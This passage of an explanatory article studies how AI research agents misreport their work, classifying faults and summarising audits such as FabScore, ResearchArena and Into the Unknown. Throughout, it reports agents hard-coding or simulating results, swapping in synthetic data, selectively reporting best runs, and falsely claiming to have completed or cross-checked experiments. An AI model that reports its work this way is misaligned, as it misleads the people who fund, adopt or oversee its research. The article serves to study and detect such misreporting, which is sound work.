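# How AI research agents come to report improvements they have not verified and procedures they did not follow

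## What research agents do and what record they leave

An AI research agent is a large language model that uses software tools to do research. It plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results, with little or no human help. Systems that produce finished scientific papers this way have existed since 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 leading AI laboratories were giving agents a sizeable part of their own research. Agents sometimes report an improvement that their measurements are too weak to support, or describe an experiment that differs, slightly or badly, from the one they ran. People often read only the report, and both faults are hard to detect from it alone.

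### The research loop

The term "research agent" has no single agreed meaning. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. An agent that only proposes hypotheses would qualify. Misreporting mostly concerns agents that go from idea to paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes that process in useful detail because its system follows the stages in a fixed order.

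The system starts with a template, a small working program that trains a simple model. The language model proposes a change to this program, drafts a plan for testing it, and rates its own idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches published papers and discards ideas too close to existing work.

The plan has to include a comparison. The agent runs the untouched template to get the baseline, which is the existing method (or its score) against which it measures any improvement. A careful plan also includes an ablation, in which the researcher removes one component from the new method and runs it again to learn whether that component produces the gain. Without ablations, the researcher can be wrong about why a method works.

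Next, a coding assistant driven by a language model edits the template and launches the experiment. If the program crashes or runs too long, the assistant receives the error message and can try up to four more times. Training a model involves random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the training data. A number called the seed fixes these choices. The same method scores differently under different seeds, so a careful researcher repeats a run with several of them and reports the mean. The score also depends on the length of training, which researchers count in epochs, or full passes through the training data. The final score should come from a held-out test set, which is data not used in development. An agent that compares ten versions on the test set and keeps the best has used the test set for development, so the winning score is no longer a fair measurement.

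After each experiment, the assistant receives the results, writes notes on them in the style of a lab journal, and decides what to run next. This repeats for up to five rounds. The assistant then fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using the notes and figures. Its instructions are to use only real results.

In the last step, a separate agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the paper. It scores the paper by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and recommends acceptance or rejection. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers from another conference, and it accepted 31% of those the conference had rejected. Their comparison figure for human reviewers, from an experiment at NeurIPS, was 17%. A more basic limit is that the reviewer receives only the text of the paper, without code or logs, so it can object to a weak argument but has almost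 no way to catch a false description of a run.

Lu and colleagues checked one paper against its files. It proposed a two-branch network for a diffusion model (a model that generates data by removing noise step by step), with one branch for overall structure and one for local detail. The numbers in its main table matched the logs exactly. But the paper said the runs had used V100 graphics processors when they had used H100s, which the agent had no way of knowing. On one dataset, a measure of error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093, and the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". Because of a coding error, the local branch did not receive the enlarged input that the design called for. Lu and colleagues also doubted the paper's explanation of its gain, which an ablation would have helped to test. The automated reviewer noted the missing ablations but only partly caught the coding error.

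### From The AI Scientist to the agents of 2026

Machines that form hypotheses, test them by experiment and use the results to form new ones existed before language models. Ding and colleagues cite the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which worked on yeast genomics. It and its successors logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form along with their provenance, the traceable link from a result to the run that produced it, so an outsider could audit each claim. Language-model agents can investigate far more varied questions, but nothing in their design guarantees such a record.

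By 2025 The AI Scientist had several successors and rivals. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a second version from Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind the first, as well as Agent Laboratory, from the chipmaker AMD and Johns Hopkins University, and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Robin searched the literature for a drug against a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. Another system, Carl, from the company Autoscience Institute, wrote four papers with varying amounts of human input. Conference reviewers who did not know Carl was a machine accepted three of them.

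Many agents in 2026 do not follow a fixed sequence of steps. A general-purpose model chooses each step as it goes, and software called a harness passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine leading agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing, each along a direction that one of the original authors had proposed. The agents started with the original paper, its code and data, a written specification of the task, and internet access. For six of the problems, they also had a machine with eight H200 graphics processors. There was no time limit, and the 135 submissions took about 1,943 hours in total, or about 14 hours each.

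About half of these directions are exploratory and have no single score to beat. In one, the agent has to find where a theory of plasma waves stops matching simulation results. It must work out which experiment would show this before running anything, so it has far more to describe in its paper than a score and a baseline.

In early trials the agents often stopped before completing the submission. Lee and colleagues therefore relaunch an agent whenever it ends its session, for up to five rounds, and have it assess the state of its workspace. The relaunching ends once the agent judges the submission complete. This process relies heavily on self-verification, the agent's own checking of whether its results are right and its task complete. Lee and colleagues found this checking lenient, as 114 of the 135 submissions then failed the researchers' integrity check.

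### How much research the laboratories delegate

The companies that build these models also use them to build the next ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on this since September 2026. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI works without humans. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, the level at which the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

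Anthropic compiled the index from its own Slack messages and other internal documents, so the numbers are self-reported. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since assessed Anthropic's pace of development, but not the index. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised another METR finding, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

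OpenAI instead counts finished tasks, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but at 35% of the work of launching them. These are again internal estimates. The failures are perhaps more relevant than the trend, because TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

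### Record, artifacts and write-up

A run leaves behind an execution record, artifacts and a write-up. The execution record is the software's log of the agent's messages, the commands it ran and the output they returned. The artifacts are the files that remain afterwards, such as code, configurations, result files, logs and saved models. Some files, such as training logs, are also part of the execution record. The write-up is the paper, report or closing message in which the agent states what it did and found.

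Logs, configuration files and write-ups are produced in different ways, so they can prove different things. A harness can log a command and its output as they happen, regardless of what the agent later writes about them. A configuration file records what somebody intended to run, which may not be what ran. A language model composes the write-up at the end, and how well it reflects the logs and configuration depends on how carefully it was written. Lee and colleagues require agents to submit the paper, code and logs, and tell them in advance that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

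Readers rarely get that much outside a benchmark. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small, but these figures are more reliable than the survey's more interpretive ones, on which two coders agreed less often. Without seeds or traces, a reader can tell from the code what an agent could have run, but not how many times the agent ran it or which result it kept.

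Even when the full record exists, people may not have time to read it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, observe that an agent's report often reaches readers who never see the code, logs or intermediate files but still use its numbers to decide whether to fund a direction, adopt a method or publish a result. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports, using Anthropic's own data, that in August 2026 agents in the company's research organisations worked 19 hours for every hour worked by the staff directing them. If those staff had done nothing but read logs, they would have had about three minutes for each hour of agent work.

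People cannot read everything that agents record, so software reads some of it. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to a human, Mint reports. The system looks for threats and for worrying behaviour that builds up gradually, which is a different task from checking whether a paper correctly states the number of training runs behind a result.

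Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave research tasks to the second AI Scientist and to Agent Laboratory. According to Undark, both systems apparently sometimes made up synthetic datasets, ran the analysis on those, and named the original dataset in the final report. On one task, the AI Scientist reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%. Shah's group knew these scores were impossible because they had added noise to the data themselves, but someone who read only the paper could have missed the problem.

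### An invented example

An invented case helps separate the possible faults. Suppose an agent has to improve an image classifier whose accuracy averages 71.0% over repeated runs. The plan calls for 400 epochs of training. The agent writes 20 variants of the classifier and trains each once, with a single seed, for 320 epochs. The best variant scores 72.1%. In its paper, the agent reports "72.1%, mean of five seeds, 400 epochs."

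Two statements in that line are false. The agent never ran the winning variant with five seeds, so 72.1% is the score of a single run, not a mean. Training also stopped at epoch 320, not 400. Someone with access to the files could confirm both errors in minutes, because the results file has 20 entries with one seed each and the training log ends at epoch 320. But the configuration file still lists the planned 400 epochs, so a checker who opened only that file would wrongly accept the second statement.

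The paper's larger claim, that the new variant beats the old classifier, is unproven. The variant may be better by a full point, a fraction of a point, or not at all. The best of 20 variants, each run once, will tend to score above the average even if none of them helps, and nothing the agent did distinguishes that effect from a real gain. Someone would have to retrain both the variant and the old classifier with new seeds to find out, because reading the logs more closely will not settle the question.

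An honest agent could have written "72.1%, best of 20 variants, one seed each, 320 epochs", which would be true but would leave the improvement unproven. Even if five new runs confirmed the gain, the original line would still misstate what the agent did. The paper's omission of the other 19 variants is harder to classify, because it involves no false statement, yet a reader who knew of them would judge the 72.1% quite differently.

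## The kinds of misreport and how to tell them apart

The invented classifier paper contains several faults, and a checker would find each in a different place. People who audit agents' work classify such faults differently and sometimes use different names for the same one, but six kinds cover most of what they describe. The kinds overlap. For example, an agent that writes "72.1%, mean of five seeds" is claiming both a score and the number of runs it carried out.

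### Six kinds of misreport

An unverified improvement is a gain that the agent reports without enough evidence to rule out noise, selection or a faulty measurement. The checker counts the runs on each side of the comparison, looks at how much the score varies between seeds, and finds out whether the agent chose the best method using the same test set it reports results on. If five runs of the old classifier ranged from 70.1% to 72.0%, a single run of the new one at 72.1% is weak evidence that the new one is better. If new runs confirm the gain, this particular fault is fixed, even if the paper's text stays the same.

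Selective reporting means running many trials and reporting only the favourable ones without saying so. To detect it, the checker lists every run in the logs that could have supplied the headline number and compares that list with the runs in the paper. Some unreported runs are harmless, such as a crashed run that the agent restarted or a two-minute run to see whether the code works. Leaving out a run is selective when the agent could see the run's score before deciding whether to report it.

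A procedure mismatch is a difference between the method in the write-up and the method the code carried out. A function with the right name in the code does not rule one out, because the function may never run, or its main steps may differ from the description. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) count both cases as mismatches in *Beyond the Text*. In one project they audited, the agent credited a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to one statistical technique when the code used another. Rerunning the code does not expose this kind of fault, and Shen and colleagues could reproduce the reported scores in eight projects where the code and the report were inconsistent. The checker has to compare the description with the code step by step, and then with the log to see which code ran.

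A misattributed number exists in the artifacts but belongs to a different experiment, metric, model or run than the one stated. A simple search for the number would succeed, so the checker must find the entry it came from and read what that entry records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a paper that reported 1.57 as a multiplier for the extra gates in a quantum circuit, when the matching entry in the agent's files was a time of 1.57 seconds. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000, a value that occurred 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

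An invented result is one that no computation produced. This is the hardest kind to establish, because the checker has to show that a computation is missing, which requires a complete record. Tracing the number to a file does not rule out invention either. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, used a coding agent to read and run the code behind AI-written papers. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which it defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal. The evaluation script generated that number by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any successes. A useful test is whether the number would have changed if the method had performed worse.

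An agent makes a false claim of completed work when it says it ran, repeated or checked something that it did not do or did not finish, whether or not the claim involves a number. Each claimed activity should have a start and an end in the execution record. Whoever checks the report should list the activities from the paper and the plan, because the agent's own checklist may be wrong. Lee and colleagues describe an agent, running on Claude Fable 5, that planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the same faulty schedule, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

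Five of the six kinds occur in the classifier paper:

| What the agent wrote or left out | What the files contain | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% is a mean | 72.1% as the score of one run | Misattributed number |
| It ran five seeds | One seed for the winning variant | False claim of completed work |
| It trained for 400 epochs | A training log that ends at epoch 320 | Procedure mismatch |
| The new variant beats the old classifier | One run, the best of 20, against an average | Unverified improvement |
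| No mention of the other 19 variants | 20 entries in the results file | Selective reporting |

The agent did measure 72.1%, so the paper has no invented result. If the agent had written "72.1% ± 0.3", the 0.3 would have been invented, because a single run has no spread.

### False, unsupported or meant to mislead

Three questions about an agent's statement are easy to confuse: whether it is false, whether the record supports it, and whether the agent meant to mislead. Answering one often leaves the others open.

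An agent might test a model in an interactive session, see 84.2% on the screen and type it into the paper without saving it. The number is true, but it isn't in the artifacts, so a checker can find it only in the execution record, and only if the harness kept the screen output. Whether a number counts as supported therefore depends partly on how much of the record the checker has. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from agents' papers by hand and found no source in the artifacts for six. Some came from earlier literature, the agent seemed to have worked out others while writing, and a few had no candidate source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues would not call any of the six fabricated on that evidence.

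A failed reproduction can mislead a checker in the same way. One agent in Shen and colleagues' collection reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but their auditing tool could reach only 30.66, a gap that looked like exaggeration. They then found that the file meant to hold the model's weights was a web page, so they recorded the case as "blocked" and kept "mismatched" for results that execution contradicts.

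The record can also support a false statement. If the Fable 5 agent had falsely written "all planned runs finished", it could have cited its own checker's output as evidence.

An agent can also mislead with real numbers. Suppose it trains a new classifier 20 times, picks the best run, and writes, "The new classifier reached 72.1%. The old classifier averages 71.0%." Both sentences are true, and anyone with the files could trace both numbers. But most readers would conclude that the new classifier is 1.1 points better, without realizing that they are comparing a best run with an average. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case from InnovationEval, a 2026 test of research agents by Epoch AI, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all.

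None of these judgements required knowing what the agent intended. The classifier files are equally consistent with an agent that confused what it had planned with what it ran and with one that chose to overstate its result. Transcripts can help narrow down the explanation. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the InnovationEval transcripts show that the agents were aware of the selection, but an agent can be aware of a practice without seeing it as misleading.

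### Hard cases

A paper's abstract may report that a method beats the baseline while an appendix notes that it lost on three of four datasets. If the abstract claims a win on all four, it is false, even though the appendix gives the correct results. If the abstract mentions only the dataset where the method won, every sentence is true, and because the agent disclosed the losses in the appendix, the strict definition of selective reporting does not apply. But many readers never reach the appendix. It seems fairest to judge the claim by the qualifications that appear alongside it, and to note the appendix as partial disclosure.

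A clearly disclosed shortfall is not a misreport. Lee and colleagues describe an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol that acknowledged its method had missed its target and done worse on three further materials, then wrote its paper around those outcomes. They fault the agent for giving up on the objective too early, which is a failure of research, but the agent reported its results honestly.

Chen and colleagues found a harder case among submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as primary author. The submission reported that a method for detecting anomalies scored 15–30% better than its rivals on real datasets. The project contained no such comparison. The scores were hard-coded near a comment that read "For demonstration, creating synthetic data".

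The scores are invented results, and describing synthetic data as real is also a procedure mismatch. The comment in the code does not excuse either fault, since readers of the paper would never see it, though it is relevant to intent. An agent planning to deceive would have little reason to label its own placeholder, so the agent may have left the label out of the write-up by accident. But an agent that reread its code before writing would have seen the comment and known what the scores were. People also helped prepare the conference's submissions, so the code alone is not enough to tell who was responsible.

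An agent that reports a "mean of ten seeds" when only nine runs finished is falsely claiming completed work, though changing one word would correct it. How much the error matters depends on why the tenth run is missing. If the machine shut down for maintenance, the mean of nine is about as good as the mean of ten. But if nine runs averaged 72% and the tenth collapsed to 10% because the method is unstable, the true mean is 65.8%, and the agent has reported selectively, leaving out the most important thing it learned. The paper would look the same in both cases, so the checker has to read the missing run's log as well as count the finished runs.

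When an agent copies its method section from its plan, the section is wrong wherever the run departed from the plan, and each of these errors is a procedure mismatch. The configuration file may also just repeat the plan, as with the classifier's 400 epochs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a paper that described an "identical schedule" across conditions when the records showed different schedules. An agent that cuts an experiment from ten datasets to four and says so may have disobeyed its instructions, but it has not misreported its work.

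### The dispute over "fabrication"

Auditors disagree most about the word "fabrication". Chen and colleagues use it for any discrepancy between the method a paper describes and its code, or between the results it reports and those the code produces. They sort fabrications by whether the discrepancy is in the data, the experiment or the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use the word only for a number that no run produced. If a number came from a run but is attached to the wrong experiment, they call it a misattribution.

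The same number can therefore receive different labels. One agent reported an error of 0.144 for a control experiment, but its files listed that value for a different arm of the study. Alfaqeeh and colleagues would classify this as a number from the wrong source. Under the instructions that Chen and colleagues gave their coding agent, it would be a "result fabrication". Those instructions describe a similar swap as a "deliberate mis-mapping", though a mismatch between a paper and a results file cannot show that the swap was deliberate. Under the same instructions, an ordinary bug, such as the coding error that kept The AI Scientist's local branch from receiving its enlarged input, would be an "experiment fabrication".

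There is a good argument for the broad usage. A wrong number does just as much harm to someone who relies on it when it came from a real run, and a checker can establish a contradiction by reading and running the code, without having to guess what the agent was thinking. The natural remedy is to have someone run the code during peer review. Chen and colleagues also suggest using fabrication rates as a training signal to discourage agents from producing discrepancies.

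That second remedy shows the problem with using one word for so many kinds of misreport. It would penalise a bug as heavily as a made-up result. It could also reward an agent for releasing less code, because Chen and colleagues count a result with no code behind it as unverifiable, which is reasonable, since a missing file can't contradict anything. An agent could therefore avoid the label by making up a number and releasing no code for it, but would receive the label for accidentally mixing up two runs.

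Alfaqeeh and colleagues object that the word "fabrication" implies a particular remedy and level of distrust. They treat fabrication as a question of intent, and it would call for detection and sanction. People who believe that agents invent numbers will build a tool to find numbers that appear nowhere in the files, and that tool will miss nearly every misattributed number. If most wrong numbers are misattributed, as in their sample, better record-keeping would help more. Agents could label their results clearly and insert values into the paper automatically instead of retyping them.

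The link they draw to intent is the weak part of their case, because an agent could attach a flattering number to the wrong experiment on purpose, and a language model could fill an empty table cell with a plausible value without any purpose. Calling a number "misattributed" therefore does not imply that the error was innocent. The narrow usage is still better, because readers can learn from it what happened in the run.

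Other auditors have partly avoided the problem. Shen and colleagues use the general term "inconsistency" regardless of intention, although they call two subtypes "fabricated". Lee and colleagues require a submission to be free of "fabrication or unverifiable claims", so failing that condition does not by itself show that an agent made anything up.

### Comparison with human research misconduct

The official definitions of human research misconduct are closer to the narrow usage. In the United States, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service funds. It defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the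 research record is inaccurate.

By these definitions, much of what Chen and colleagues call fabrication would be falsification if a person did it knowingly. An invented result corresponds to fabrication. Procedure mismatches and misattributed numbers are closer to falsification, and so is selective reporting, because its definition includes omitting results. A false claim of completed work could be either, depending on whether the researcher also made up results for the missing work. An unverified improvement usually fits neither category. Someone who accurately reports a weak comparison but draws too strong a conclusion from it has done poor science, and Report on Research Compliance (2024) quotes the rule as excluding "honest error or differences of opinion".

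A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to Mondaq's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule with Modernized and Streamlined Regulations*. Acting knowingly means being aware of the act, and acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. National Law Review's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule Modernized and Streamlined Regulations* reports that the department had proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith" but dropped the definition after commenters argued that it did not make the rule clearer.

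The categories that describe acts apply reasonably well to an agent, but those that describe states of mind do not. The files can show that an agent reported nine seeds as ten, but not whether that was falsification or honest error, and it is unclear whether a language model has the relevant states of mind. Recklessness is easier to apply to the people who use the agent. A researcher who knows that agents often misreport their runs but submits an agent's paper without checking it against the logs is arguably indifferent to a known risk, whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

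## How often audits find misreported work

Since 2025, several research groups have checked agent-written papers against the code and logs behind them and counted the discrepancies. The rates they found range from 0.4% to 84%. Some of that range comes from differences between agents, but much of it comes from what the auditors chose to count.

An early figure came from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks drawn from conference workshops. According to Lee and colleagues, it found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. Newer models have since replaced those agents, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Later audits recorded what went wrong in more detail.

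### Checking each number against the code

FabScore, which has the same first author as MLR-Bench, Hui Chen, examines a paper one number at a time. Chen and colleagues applied it to 144 papers that came with code. Thirty were from the first AI Scientist, 30 from MLR-Agent (the research agent from MLR-Bench), and 30 from FARS, a 2026 system from the company Analemma. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, half accepted and half rejected.

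A coding agent carries out all four stages of FabScore. It first extracts the numerical results from the paper's tables and results section, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a separate claim. It then reads the code and any stored logs, looking for contradictions. If reading does not settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts. "Verified" means the code or a run supports the claim. Three verdicts are for fabrications in the data, the experiment or the result. The other two, "no code files" and "insufficient evidence", are for claims the agent could not settle.

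FabScore gives a claim with several faults only one label, for whichever fault comes first in the order data, experiment, result. If an agent ran the wrong experiment and also miscopied the score, FabScore counts only an experiment fabrication.

The 144 papers contained 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of them, could not settle 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated, a broad label that includes ordinary bugs. Chen and colleagues then had a language model sort the fabricated claims by reason.

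| Verdict | Claims | Most common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication | 99 | Synthetic data in place of the real data described (64.6%); wrong or non-existent dataset name (21.2%); values that conflict with the data files (14.1%) |
| Experiment fabrication | 1,174 | Simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment (44.6%); wrong formula or metric (24.0%); steps that differ from the description (18.8%) |
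| Result fabrication | 206 | Conflict with stored logs or files (85.9%); conflict with a new run (10.2%); mathematically impossible value (2.9%) |

Simulated and hard-coded values account for about 520 claims, more than a third of the fabrications. Many of these would count as invented results even under a narrow definition, because the reported number does not depend on how well the method worked. Wrong formulas and metrics account for about 280 more, and some of those are probably honest mistakes.

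This is compatible with Alfaqeeh and colleagues' finding that almost every number in their sample had a source in the files, because the script that contains a hard-coded number counts as its source.

Six people with experience in AI research checked FabScore's detections on 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each detection separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 detections in those papers, so a claim that FabScore flags almost always has something wrong with it. They agreed with FabScore on the type of fabrication in 119.

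The checkers did not look for fabrications that FabScore had missed, because searching whole papers by hand would have taken too long. FabScore's recall, the share of real discrepancies that it finds, is therefore unknown, but it may not be very high. FabScore normally uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Chen and colleagues tried OpenAI's Codex on the same 30 papers, it flagged 337 claims, and the human checkers confirmed 270 of them. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 real discrepancies. Chen and colleagues preferred Claude Code because it raised fewer false alarms, which is sensible when a false alarm could mean wrongly accusing someone of fabrication. That choice also means that 21.2% is more likely to be too low than too high for these papers.

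That overall rate averages sources with very different rates. FabScore classed 0.4% of claims as fabricated in the FARS papers, 13.9% in those from the AI Scientist and 50.9% in those from MLR-Agent. Among the conference submissions, the rate was 11.7% for accepted papers and 53.6% for rejected ones. The 27 rejected papers contributed about half of all fabricated claims, so a different mix of papers could easily have halved or doubled the overall rate.

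The rate for accepted papers is less reassuring than it looks. FabScore could not settle 68.5% of the claims in them, mostly because the code lacked usable evidence. Of the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated.

The AI reviewers at Agents4Science missed most of these problems. FabScore counted 1,027 fabricated claims across 38 of the 54 submissions, and the AI reviews raised concerns about 13.8% of them. They caught about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications, which are much more common. The 49 reviews that raised a relevant concern usually pointed to a contradiction within the paper, and only two noted a mismatch between the paper and the code.

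### Reading papers beside their files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, relied on people to find the discrepancies. The researchers built ResearchArena, a simple framework in which a general-purpose coding agent chooses an idea within a given topic, runs experiments and writes a paper, with only short guidelines. Three agents each wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117. Two of the researchers then examined every paper together with its code and results.

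| Problem found | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper disagrees with its own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or paper | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |

The paper's introduction gives Kimi Code's 72% as the figure for departures from the plan, but the detailed results show that it is the figure for references.

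The first row comes closest to measuring how often experiments are misreported. It counts papers that report numbers that differ from the result files, or settings or components that the code lacks. This applies to 44 of the 117 papers, or 38%. In one, Claude Code claimed to have tested compiler optimisations on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. In another, Kimi Code wrote target scores into its program and generated the "results" of individual runs by sampling around those targets.

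The third row is mostly about weak research. Zhang and colleagues count an experiment as too small if, for example, it uses one small dataset where the question needs several, or a single seed where the outcome depends on chance. An agent that claims an improvement on such evidence has not verified it. But Codex often described its papers as pilot or feasibility studies, so readers could give the results less weight.

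Codex's caution may also help explain its low rate of discrepancies. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, against 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, so it had less to misreport. Kimi Code planned the most but spent the least time, about four hours per paper compared with 13 for Claude Code. An agent that plans so many experiments and spends so little time on them has to cut some, admit that it has not done them, or write as though it had.

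The fourth row is harder to interpret because it includes baselines and ablations that the agent planned but never ran. These count as misreports only if the paper implies that the agent ran them.

Human inspection avoids the risk that one language model overlooks another's mistakes, but the two inspectors here worked together and could see AI-written reviews, so their findings are not two independent opinions. Their judgement matters most where a standard is vague, such as how many datasets are needed to answer a question. There is much less room for disagreement about whether a number in a paper matches a results file.

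Before the inspection, Zhang and colleagues submitted the papers to an automated reviewer from Stanford that takes only the manuscript as input. It gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, close to its average of 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When the three coding agents reviewed the same papers with access to the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points.

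### Follow-ups to real scientific papers

The agents in ResearchArena chose their own ideas, so they could pick questions that were easy to test. In *Into the Unknown*, the audit from October 2026, the questions were chosen by ten scientists, most of them with ties to US Department of Energy national laboratories. The scientists also said what a successful paper would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to these.

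Each problem has scientific criteria, such as a target for accuracy, and integrity criteria, which cover anything that would make the work untrustworthy whatever its result. A valid submission has to pass the integrity criteria, include all the required files, and meet the scientist's standard. The agents received all of these conditions in their instructions, so they were not failing tests they did not know about.

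GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the study, graded every submission four times. A criterion counted as met if the model marked it as met in at least three of the four gradings, and a submission passed the integrity check only if it met every integrity criterion. No submission was valid overall, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check.

| Agent | Papers passing every integrity criterion (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them (of 15) | Share of integrity criteria met |
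|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

The most common violation was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 falsely claimed that work had been completed. Less often, submissions used held-out data during development (23), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), misreported a baseline (15), or presented hard-coded values as computed results (2). Many submissions fell into several categories.

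Lee and colleagues also read the transcripts of 64 runs. In one, GLM-5.3 had to reproduce four known results before starting its own experiments. While the first reproduction was still running, it wrote that it had run all four and cross-checked them. When the first finished, its result was far from the known value.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing submissions as "not honest", but their test does not support so strong a label, because a submission can fail over a single unverifiable claim. Still, the number of papers that contradicted their own evidence suggests that the problems often went beyond poor records.

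The larger weakness is that Astra judged submissions that included its own. A model that makes a mistake while writing a paper may well overlook the same mistake while grading it, even if it doesn't favour its own work. Lee and colleagues tested the judge in two ways, but neither settles whether Astra overlooked such mistakes. First, they checked how consistently it graded 52 submissions, though a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. All four of Astra's gradings agreed on whether a submission passed the integrity check in 86.5% of cases, compared with 69.2% for an alternative judge running on Claude Opus 5.5.

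Second, they asked the scientists to assess papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written which. The automated grading matched all 41 of the scientists' judgements on whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists were asked about the research direction, the paper's main weaknesses and its scientific quality, not about whether its numbers matched the logs, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the integrity verdicts are correct. It also included no papers by Astra.

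ResearchArena offers some indirect evidence on whether agents favour their own work, since each of its three agents reviewed all the papers. Codex gave its own papers an average of 3.9 and Claude Code's 2.9, while the other two reviewers preferred Claude Code's. This pattern suggests favouritism, though Codex's preference may have been justified, since human inspectors found far fewer discrepancies in Codex's papers. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to some reviewers being stricter than others. Mild favouritism could plausibly have added a pass or two to Astra's total in *Into the Unknown*, but it is unlikely to explain why Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria when six agents met between 54% and 67%.

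Parts of the *Into the Unknown* paper also describe an earlier version of the study, with 105 submissions. The paper's list of nine agents includes only seven, omitting Astra and Opus 5.5. In discussing running times, the paper says GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent to pass the integrity check on any submission, but the main results, which cover all nine agents, contradict this. A smaller gap is that the breakdown by category explains at most two of Astra's four failures, one as a false claim of completed work and one as use of held-out data.

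### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

FabScore's 21.2% is a share of claims, ResearchArena's 38% and the 84% from *Into the Unknown* are shares of papers, and MLR-Bench's 80% is a share of tasks. This difference alone can turn a small number into a large one. Suppose that 2% of the claims in agents' papers are wrong and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that a given claim is right is 0.98, so the chance that all the claims in a 50-claim paper are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

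0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

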